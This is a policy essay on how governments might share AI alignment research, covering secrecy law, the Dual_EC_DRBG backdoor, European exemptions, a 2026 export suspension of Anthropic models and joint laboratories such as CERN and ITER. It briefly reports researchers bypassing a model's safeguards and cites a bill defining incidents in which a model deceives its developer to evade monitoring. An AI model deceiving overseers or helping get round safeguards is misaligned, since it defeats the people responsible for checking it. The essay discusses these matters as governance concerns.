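The closest thing to an American rule in favour of openness is National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1985. Three years earlier the Pentagon had made researchers withdraw about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego, and universities feared it would happen again. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. It may not otherwise restrict unclassified federally funded research unless a statute allows it.

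Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, and the Defense Department did so again in 2010. No president is publicly known to have revoked it, and the export rules contain a similar exclusion for fundamental research. The directive has held fairly well in hard cases. In late 2011, a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Because the work was unclassified, the government had no ready power to forbid publication. The board reversed its position in 2012 after a review, and both papers were published in full.

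Pressure on universities has been less visible. In 2004, two university associations surveyed 20 institutions and found 138 research awards with troubling clauses, such as required approval before publishing or limits on foreign staff. Universities negotiated many of these clauses away, but some accepted them. A university that accepts them can lose the export rules' exclusion for fundamental research.

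The directive protects a university scientist who wants to publish an alignment result, such as a way of detecting deception in AI models. It doesn't oblige anyone to publish, and it doesn't cover a company's proprietary work or classified work. A president could revoke it without the approval of Congress.

Other American rules let the government impose secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. At an agency's request, the office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if it was made without public money. More than 6,000 such orders were in force in 2022. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device, but the government withdrew the order after public protest. The Act covers only inventions for which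 someone seeks a patent, so alignment researchers could avoid it by publishing their methods instead of applying for patents.

Private AI researchers could not avoid a secrecy rule like the one the United States has for nuclear weapons. Information about the design of these weapons is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if no official has classified it. In 1979 the US government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. The courts never settled whether applying the rule to private citizens is constitutional.

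The default matters because officials rarely get into trouble for keeping something secret. Under the 1985 directive, a result stays open unless an official restricts it. If Congress put advanced AI under a version of the nuclear rule, results would be secret until an official released them, and many harmless alignment results would probably stay secret because nobody had reviewed them.

### A standard that the NSA influenced

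*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* would have a body like NIST decide what counts as an alignment method. NIST's work on encryption shows how a security agency could influence such a body. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating random numbers, which software needs in order to make encryption keys that nobody can guess. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

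The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. It also uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, published in the standard. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q and takes the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next state.

Now suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. That person sees an output and recovers *s*Q by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. The rest is one multiplication:

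*e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P

This reveals the next state, and therefore every later "random" number and the keys that software makes from them.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they couldn't show that anyone knew *e*, and NIST kept the generator. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST told people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 the network company Juniper found that intruders had changed the point Q in its firewalls, which may have let someone else's spies exploit a design that had probably served American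 ones.

The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST had too few cryptographers of its own to challenge it. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to hire more and to stop deferring to the NSA. NIST had done better a few years before the faulty standard, when it chose the encryption method AES through an open contest. Cryptographers around the world tried to break one another's entries, and NIST picked a Belgian design.

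An alignment authority would need its own experts and outside critics for the same reason. It would also need the power to act on a warning. Publication let Shumow and Ferguson find the generator's flaw within about a year, but their warning didn't get it withdrawn.

The NSA now has a larger role in evaluating AI than it had in setting encryption standards. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is among the bodies consulted. Because the tests are secret, outside researchers can't check them as Shumow and Ferguson checked the generator.

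### Exemptions in European law

European AI laws leave out most of the work that a state would want to hide. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a company that builds such a system for an army is also exempt. If the company also sells the system for civilian use, the Act applies to that use. The Act also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, so a laboratory's experimental model may be exempt even when no army is involved.

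The EU's members could not easily have agreed to anything else, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The treaties also let a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and governments could invoke that right against an EU duty to share alignment research. The EU's highest court has ruled that governments can't escape EU law merely by citing national security, and it has applied privacy rules to telephone companies that stored data for security agencies. But the AI Act's wording on the "type of entity" seems to rule out a similar argument for regulating AI contractors.

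The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. Parties don't have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention" at all.

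Governments can stretch some of these exemptions more easily than others. A military purpose is fairly easy to recognise, while almost any advanced AI project could relate to national security interests. The convention leaves each party to judge for itself whether a project does. A sharing arrangement could instead require a government to tell a cleared foreign official that it was withholding a result and why. The official's government wouldn't learn the method, but it could count how often the exemption was used.

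### The suspension of June 2026

The American government can quickly cut off foreigners' access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone.

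A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls in this way. The order could apply to Anthropic's staff because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The 2018 export control statute also exempts most such decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court.

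The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI, the AI centre within the Commerce Department, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

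Ten days before the suspension, Executive Order 14409 stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. This didn't protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department already had export powers under another law. A promise in one rule not to restrict AI research would be equally weak if officials could still restrict it under another.

The suspension interrupted safety research as well as business. Foreign researchers who were studying the two models, including any at Anthropic, lost access to them for nearly three weeks. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so an order of this kind probably wouldn't apply to a published alignment method. But researchers abroad can't test whether a method works on the newest models if the US government cuts off their access, which it can do overnight.

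The affair also led Anthropic to share more safety information with the American government. The company promised its American partners early access to models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and joint research with a large allocation of computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, American bodies received Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release on 1 September and the Institute did not. A company that has just lost its main products for three weeks is likely to be careful about what it shares abroad, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

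Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### What American companies have to disclose

No general federal statute yet requires AI developers to publish their safety research. The main national measures in early December 2026 were voluntary or still before Congress:

| Measure | Status | What developers would provide | Who would see it |
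|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | In force, voluntary for companies | Access to advanced models for up to 30 days before other partners get them | Federal agencies |
| White House accord (September) | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits | Mainly company boards |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Reports within 7 days of finding dangerous activity | Commerce Department, and congressional leaders in the worst cases |
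| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Safety plans, audit reports and risk assessments, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public, with redactions, but only officials for incidents |

The Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 then told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access, with nondisclosure rules to protect the companies. Agencies can share their test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that, in August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework. A commentary in Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their detailed tests classified but publish the thresholds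 that trigger a review. Outsiders would then know which models the government was reviewing, though not what it found.

The White House accord deals much more with companies monitoring their own work than with companies monitoring each other's. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which reports call SpaceX or xAI) signed it on 29 September. They promised controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Those meetings could become a way for them to share alignment research, but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty.

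On 3 December the companies said they would form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The planned controls would monitor alignment in critical areas and stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

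The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with sponsors from both parties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, follow them, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Reportable incidents include loss of control over a model, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the danger. Those are alignment failures, so the bill would regularly give the government evidence that it now gets mostly when companies volunteer it.

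But a developer could redact anything published under these rules to protect trade secrets, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last term could cover the methods that a duty to share alignment research would be meant to make available. The developer would have to give a reason for each redaction and send the full document to the Commerce Department. The US government would then hold alignment methods that it had no duty to share with the public or other governments.

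The bill does even less about the government's own work. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The bill also covers only models offered or used in commerce, so a model a national laboratory built for its own secret work would probably not be covered. A contractor that supplied a model for confidential security work could delay its public report until it deployed the model elsewhere, as long as it told the Commerce Department immediately.

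One part of the bill would restrain the executive. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the grounds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress would receive a copy. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, but they might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

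The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. The Commerce Department would choose which models the bill covers and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Legislators would at least hear of a danger from someone other than the agency or company that caused it.

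Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised investigations of AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They will be able to issue subpoenas, but would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

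### Oversight in China

China has institutions that resemble some of these. The National People's Congress approves laws and budgets, state auditors examine ministries, and citizens have been able to request government information since 2008. But the Communist Party controls the courts and the legislature, and the armed forces answer to a party-led commission. Officials may refuse an information request to protect state secrets, public security or social stability. A 2024 revision of the secrecy law gave firmer protection to "work secrets", internal matters that aren't state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed.

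The Chinese Communist Party's leaders can discipline officials severely, which constrains Chinese agencies, but outsiders seldom learn what the leaders have ordered an agency to do. If the leaders decided to share alignment research, they could probably make laboratories comply faster than an American president could. But no court or legislature would be likely to stop them from reversing that decision, and China has no equivalent of a congressional hearing from which a foreign government could learn that something had gone wrong.

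China's rules on software flaws show how a duty to disclose can work there. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and they may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. That year, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry. Western researchers have since found signs that Chinese intelligence agencies have access to the reports.

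Alignment failures could also reach the Chinese state quickly and foreigners late or never. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would make few more of these failures public, since they cover only services offered to the public. Most of what is known about safety work inside Chinese military and intelligence laboratories therefore comes from their published papers, procurement notices and foreign intelligence, none of which would show what a laboratory had chosen to withhold.

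## Joint laboratories, pooled money and immediate publication

Foreign partners can't send auditors into a government's laboratories or sue it in its own courts for keeping results secret, but they can set up a joint institution with it that it wouldn't want to lose. Such an institution can sometimes keep its members cooperating even if it has no power to punish them.

### What a member loses by leaving

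Paying into a joint laboratory can give a government a reason to stay, because the money may have bought something that only members can use. The spending alone is not a reason, since staying won't bring the money back. Suppose a government's share of a new laboratory costs 100 and membership brings benefits worth 120. If the government learns before building starts that its share will rise to 130, it does better not to join. If it learns this after paying 80, it has only 50 left to pay for benefits worth 120, so it does better to stay.

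Publication weakens this hold. If 90 of the 120 comes from results anyone can read, a government that leaves loses only 30, less than the 50 it would still have to pay if it stayed. A laboratory that publishes everything has little to withhold from a member that leaves, and publishing would be the main purpose of a joint laboratory for alignment research.

A member that leaves may also lose access to a part it needs that only another member supplies. Its researchers may lose their jobs or move abroad, and it gives up its vote on what the institution does next.

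Four large projects show how strong these ties can be. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The International Space Station has been in orbit since 1998. Intelsat ran the first global system of communications satellites.

| Project | How a member could leave | Who left | What leaving cost | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
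| CERN | By giving notice, after the first seven years | Yugoslavia in 1961, Spain in 1968 | Spain lost researchers and spent about 15 years outside | Spanish physicists still analysed CERN data |
| ITER | By giving notice, after the first ten years (the host can't leave) | The United States in 1998, before the present treaty | Over four years without a say in the redesign | The other partners kept designing the reactor |
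| Space Station | With one year's notice | Nobody, though Russia said it would | Russia would have lost its only space station | Joint crews and operations |
| Intelsat | With three months' notice | No major member, though some built rival systems | Members that built rivals had to pay for them | A private company took over in 2001 |

### CERN and the members that couldn't pay

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. But members don't have to share their own information if they think this would harm their security. Britain could therefore help to found CERN while building nuclear weapons. A joint alignment laboratory on this model would publish its own work but wouldn't require members to disclose their secret programmes.

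The convention sends unresolved disputes between members to the International Court of Justice, though none has ever reached it. Its other rules mostly concern money. A country that joins late must help pay for equipment the others have already bought, so it gains little by waiting. A member that owes more than two years' dues loses its vote.

Yugoslavia struggled to pay its CERN dues from the start. The Dutch edition of the convention, *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, records that eight other countries offered to cover about two-thirds of them until the end of 1956. The convention barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first seven years. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, the country gave formal notice on 29 September 1961, seven years to the day after the convention came into force, and left at the end of that year.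 The seven-year rule may have delayed its departure.

Spain joined CERN in 1961 and soon asked to pay less. CERN's *Member states* lists cuts in Spain's dues of 50%, 35% and 20% for 1964 to 1966. In 1968 Spain asked for another 50% cut for five years and said it would otherwise leave, as the Spanish physicist Aguilar-Benitez recounts in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (2023). It left that December. CERN's budget had been rising to pay for a new accelerator, and Spain said it could not afford its share, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982).

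Three of the researchers who had been building up particle physics at Spain's nuclear institute left it after the country withdrew from CERN. Some doctoral students stayed at CERN or moved to other laboratories abroad. The few who remained in Madrid kept analysing CERN's data with help from a group at the laboratory. The withdrawal therefore did most harm to physicists, who had little say in it. But they campaigned to return, and Spain rejoined in 1983 with dues that started at 30% of the normal rate.

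Spain then fell behind on its payments twice more, and by November 2012 it owed 137 million Swiss francs. It probably kept its vote even then, because if its annual dues were close to the 85 million francs it paid in 2023, it owed less than two years' worth. Aguilar-Benitez concludes that Spain is "not the most reliable partner".

Larger members can get better terms by threatening to leave. In the late 1980s, British science advisers privately told their minister that they would eventually have to recommend leaving CERN unless Britain's dues fell substantially, according to The Scientist's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*. Britain remained a member.

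CERN itself ended its relationship with Russia, which had never been a member. According to CERN, the two worked together under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice. In December 2023, CERN's council decided to let the agreement lapse because of the invasion of Ukraine. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 found posts with European or American institutes and could stay, and that roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave could use CERN's data for another year.

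CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million francs a year in Russian payments, and equipment worth 50 million francs. They could afford this, and they had more than two years after the invasion to move Russian tasks to other institutes. CERN still works with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, but will not start new projects there. The institute gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia.

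### ITER and the year Congress paid nothing

The United States, China and Russia are all members of the ITER fusion project, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. So rivals do sometimes build a laboratory together, at least when the technology is decades from practical use.

The United States left an earlier version of ITER in 1998 over its cost and management, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). The others continued without it. Two leading members of the House science committee later warned that "we may lose the chance to join as a partner", the article reports, and the United States rejoined the negotiations in January 2003. Rejoining cost the United States little because construction had not started.

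Leaving is much harder under the treaty that followed, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. If it leaves once the reactor is running, it must also help pay to dismantle it. Members give one another free licences to use the inventions they make for ITER in publicly funded fusion research, and they can't revoke these licences even if they leave. ITER must publish its scientific results, after a reasonable delay for patents. But no member has to transfer technology if this would break its own export control laws.

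These terms kept the United States in ITER but couldn't make Congress pay. The Bush administration asked for $160 million for 2008. According to AIP, Congress voted "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and forbade officials to make up the loss from the rest of the fusion budget. It left only $10.7 million, for supporting research. World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter* put the total American commitment at $1.1 billion. ITER's treaty provides no court for such disputes, only consultation, mediation and, if both sides agree, arbitration.

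The Department of Energy deferred its cash payment but kept its project office open and left its staff in France. Congress provided $124 million for 2009 (*U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding*, 2009). According to AIP, the United States skipped its cash payments for 2016 and 2017 and ran up a debt of $65 million. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* puts American contributions between 2007 and 2023 at over $2.9 billion.

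Congress may have kept returning to ITER because members contribute mostly in equipment. American companies build the reactor's central magnet, so much of the money stays in the United States and goes to firms that want the work to continue. Contributing equipment also makes members hard to replace. Russia delivered one of the reactor's ring-shaped magnets in early 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Nobody else was making that magnet, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

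A government that can't easily leave ITER can still wait for the treaty to expire. The treaty lasts 35 years from October 2007 and normally reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down. Under ITER's 2024 schedule, the main fusion experiments will begin in 2039, within those five years. The members will probably have to extend the treaty, and any of them can veto an extension.

### The Space Station's two halves

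When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, neither Russia nor the United States could run the International Space Station alone. Russian engines and cargo ships raise the station's orbit, which would otherwise decay. The American half provides most of the electricity and uses gyroscopes to keep the station pointing the right way.

Russian officials threatened to leave the International Space Station anyway. In July 2022 Yuri Borisov, the new head of the Russian space agency, announced that Russia would withdraw after 2024. That same month NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that someone aboard would always know how to run each half of the station. In 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028.

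Needing a partner's equipment doesn't always keep a collaboration going. Russia was supplying the rocket and the landing platform for a European Mars rover when the European Space Agency ended that cooperation in 2022. The agency had to replace both and delay the launch to 2028 at the earliest. European governments could accept a late rover, but the International Space Station had people living in it, and either side could have lost it by withdrawing.

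Mutual dependence also fades once one side finds a substitute. From 2011 until SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, the United States had no crewed spacecraft of its own and bought seats on Russian ones. American cargo ships have since raised the International Space Station's orbit too, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down.

A joint alignment laboratory could copy this arrangement if one country supplied the computing power and another supplied the advanced models for researchers to study. But computing power is much easier to replace than half a space station. If the partners fell out, the country with the models could rent it elsewhere, while the other would have to make do with older models or ones whose weights anyone can download.

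### Intelsat and the price of a quick start

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US sought partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In 1964 it set up Intelsat through interim agreements with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems.

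Votes depended on how much international telephone traffic a country had, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. New members could reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. On budgets, contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could eventually pass these decisions without European votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

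The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate new ones later, which it did. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and gave Intelsat control of the system, which an American company had been managing. They also made it easier for members to set up separate satellite systems. Forethought points out that all sides had expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States had traded later influence for early speed and control. If the United States expects its lead in AI to grow, it will be less willing to make that trade.

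Intelsat kept its members while it offered a service they couldn't get elsewhere, and for over a decade it had a near-monopoly in international satellite communications. Then members launched domestic and regional satellites, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. The United States also lost much of its interest in winning over developing countries when the Cold War ended. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. A joint AI laboratory could decline in the same way, but much faster, if companies offered its members better models than it could build.

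### Results that a government can't take back

Publication binds a government differently. It is permanent for past results but does nothing to secure the next one.

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should put new DNA sequences in public databases within 24 hours. Daily release helped the laboratories coordinate and check one another's work, and it made the sequences harder to patent. But it conflicted with rules on publicly funded data in Germany, Japan and France, which had to make exceptions to stay in the project. They had little choice, because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were paying for about 90% of the human sequencing.

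Partners could also spot a breach quickly. Each laboratory had taken on particular parts of the genome, so if it stopped releasing data, the others would soon see a gap. Quick detection makes a promise to share worth keeping. Alignment research has no comparable map of its parts, but a laboratory could agree to publish its test results and experiment records every day, including the failures, and others would notice a gap.

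The rule didn't stop others from using the public data without sharing their own. Celera, a company that began sequencing the human genome in 1998, used the public data but restricted access to its own. The public laboratories kept publishing anyway. A government that published its alignment methods would have to expect some of its rivals to behave like Celera, but if its aim was to make their systems safer, it would still have achieved that.

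A government can also stop sharing when it thinks others are profiting from its results. Since 1952, countries have sent samples of flu viruses to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization, whose experts use them to choose strains for vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, where more people had died of H5N1 bird flu than anywhere else, announced that it had stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians might not be able to afford. Indonesia couldn't recall the viruses it had already sent, but it could bargain with new samples, which the network needed because flu viruses keep changing.

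After four years of talks, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It isn't a treaty, and it says only that countries should share viruses promptly. But manufacturers that receive the viruses must sign contracts with the WHO, promising to provide some of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. They also help pay for the laboratory network and for preparations in poorer countries. Their contributions were initially set to total $28 million a year. No flu pandemic has happened since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, or whether their governments would let the vaccines leave the country.

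The framework gives countries a reason to keep sharing, because they get something in return for as long as the system works. An exchange of alignment research could do the same by giving members early access to advanced models for testing as long as they kept publishing. AI companies would have to agree to this by contract, and the American government could still block foreigners' access, as it did in June 2026.

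### The network of AI institutes and the Alignment Project

The ten members of the network of national AI institutes have much less to lose than the members of these older projects. Britain coordinates the network, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network publishes no common budget, and its members appear to pay for their own work. They signed no treaty, so any member can stop taking part.

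The network's members marked the completion of their first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, which advises outside testers on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs. Because advice of this kind is published, a country that left the network could still benefit from it.

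A departing member would lose influence over how others test AI. The United States clearly values this influence. NIST notes that the consensus from the network's meeting in San Diego reflects many of the American institute's own efforts. This gives members a reason to stay, but a weak one, because a government with the most advanced models could probably persuade others to adopt its methods from outside the network.

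Members can also stay in the network and share very little. In a paper written for the network, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods as openly as possible. It also accepts "selective disclosure", which means withholding test data on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how to break a model's safeguards. This exception is sensible, but members could abuse it as easily as redaction.

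The Alignment Project comes closer to pooling money for alignment research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included the Canadian institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, it had £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Some researchers also get computing power.

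The Alignment Project's funders can't take back what its grants have already produced, but they can decline to pay for another round. They could also insist on rapid publication, as the main funders of the Human Genome Project did. Those funders could make other countries follow this rule because they paid for nearly all of the work. The Alignment Project, by contrast, pays for a small part of a field in which companies do much of the best research with their own money. Most of its grants probably go to people who would publish anyway. The project usefully adds to open alignment research, but it does little to make a government disclose what it would otherwise keep secret.

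### Plans for a joint AI laboratory

"CERN for AI" has become a popular name for very different plans. The Simon Institute, a policy group in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Some would test models for safety, while others would give European companies more computing power or build advanced models to compete with American ones.

The best-funded European plans are mainly about computing power and independence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that researchers and companies could share. Later that year the Commission set up RAISE, a €107 million pilot to help scientists use AI in their work, but alignment is at most a small part of either project.

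*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership to build advanced models among "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that can't individually keep up with the United States and China. The memo estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the chip cluster used for it will cost over $20 billion.

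Abecassis and colleagues think the partners could still compete if they pooled their chips, data and people. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the memo suggests that higher salaries and an inspiring project could bring many of them home. But that figure includes anyone with a tie to another country, even people who have built their careers in California. Abecassis and colleagues also concede that the partners can't match American or Chinese spending in the short term and would have to bet on cheaper approaches.

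Such a partnership could retain its members better than a laboratory that only published papers. Training a model costs a great deal, but letting another country use it costs relatively little, so a member that left would save some money but lose access to the model. The partners could keep the model for themselves and publish their alignment research. Similarly, ITER's members already publish scientific results but license their inventions to one another. The safety laboratory that Ho and colleagues propose would divide its results in much the same way.

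The location of the chips would affect how tightly a joint laboratory bound its members. Russia and Japan can't easily take back the magnets they made for ITER, which are now in France. A partner that kept its data centres on its own territory could disconnect them on the day it left. A shared data centre in one country would bind the other partners more tightly, but the host could seize it. The partners would also depend on chips designed in the United States, which could restrict the supply.

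The larger difficulty is that a partnership of bridge powers would mostly bind governments that have few secrets about advanced AI to share. The United States and China would be free to read its published alignment research and give nothing back. They might offer something in return if they wanted a say in its work or access to its models, but the partnership would first have to get close to the frontier.

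Critics of these plans argue that a research centre without enforcement power would not change anyone's incentives. They think the world lacks political will and enforcement rather than research, so governments should first agree on red lines for AI and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The critics also doubt that governments would fund the kind of centre that might help. They expect a European laboratory to join the race without making it safer and to end up two or three generations behind the leading companies.

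The older projects partly answer the criticism about incentives. ITER couldn't punish Congress for paying nothing in 2008, but Congress paid the next year. Nobody could have forced Russia to stay in the Space Station project, and it stayed. A joint centre might also make enforcement possible, since inspectors can't enforce a red line until somebody works out how to tell whether a model has crossed it. Governments could start this research before they agreed on the red lines, as American and Soviet scientists tested their measuring methods before the test ban treaty came into force.

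The critics are right about work that governments do outside the joint institution. CERN's members kept their weapons laboratories, and cooperation in orbit did not let NASA see Russia's military satellites. If the United States and China founded a joint alignment laboratory, each could still send it routine problems and keep the important ones at home. Sending their best alignment researchers to the joint laboratory would make this harder, because a secret programme would then have fewer people who could make a discovery worth hiding. This would help less as AI systems took over more of the research.

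## How institutions become hard to change, and how often they do

A joint laboratory can keep its members because they would lose something by leaving. Other institutions persist even when their members would prefer something else, because changing them has become difficult. Social scientists call this lock-in. It results from path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to reach. Supporters of a sharing arrangement hope for some lock-in because it could keep a government from leaving if it came to regret joining, though it could also keep governments in a bad arrangement.

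### How an early lead becomes permanent

Economists first worked out the theory for technologies. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. The same reasoning applies to governments that choose, one after another, between two standards for testing AI models.

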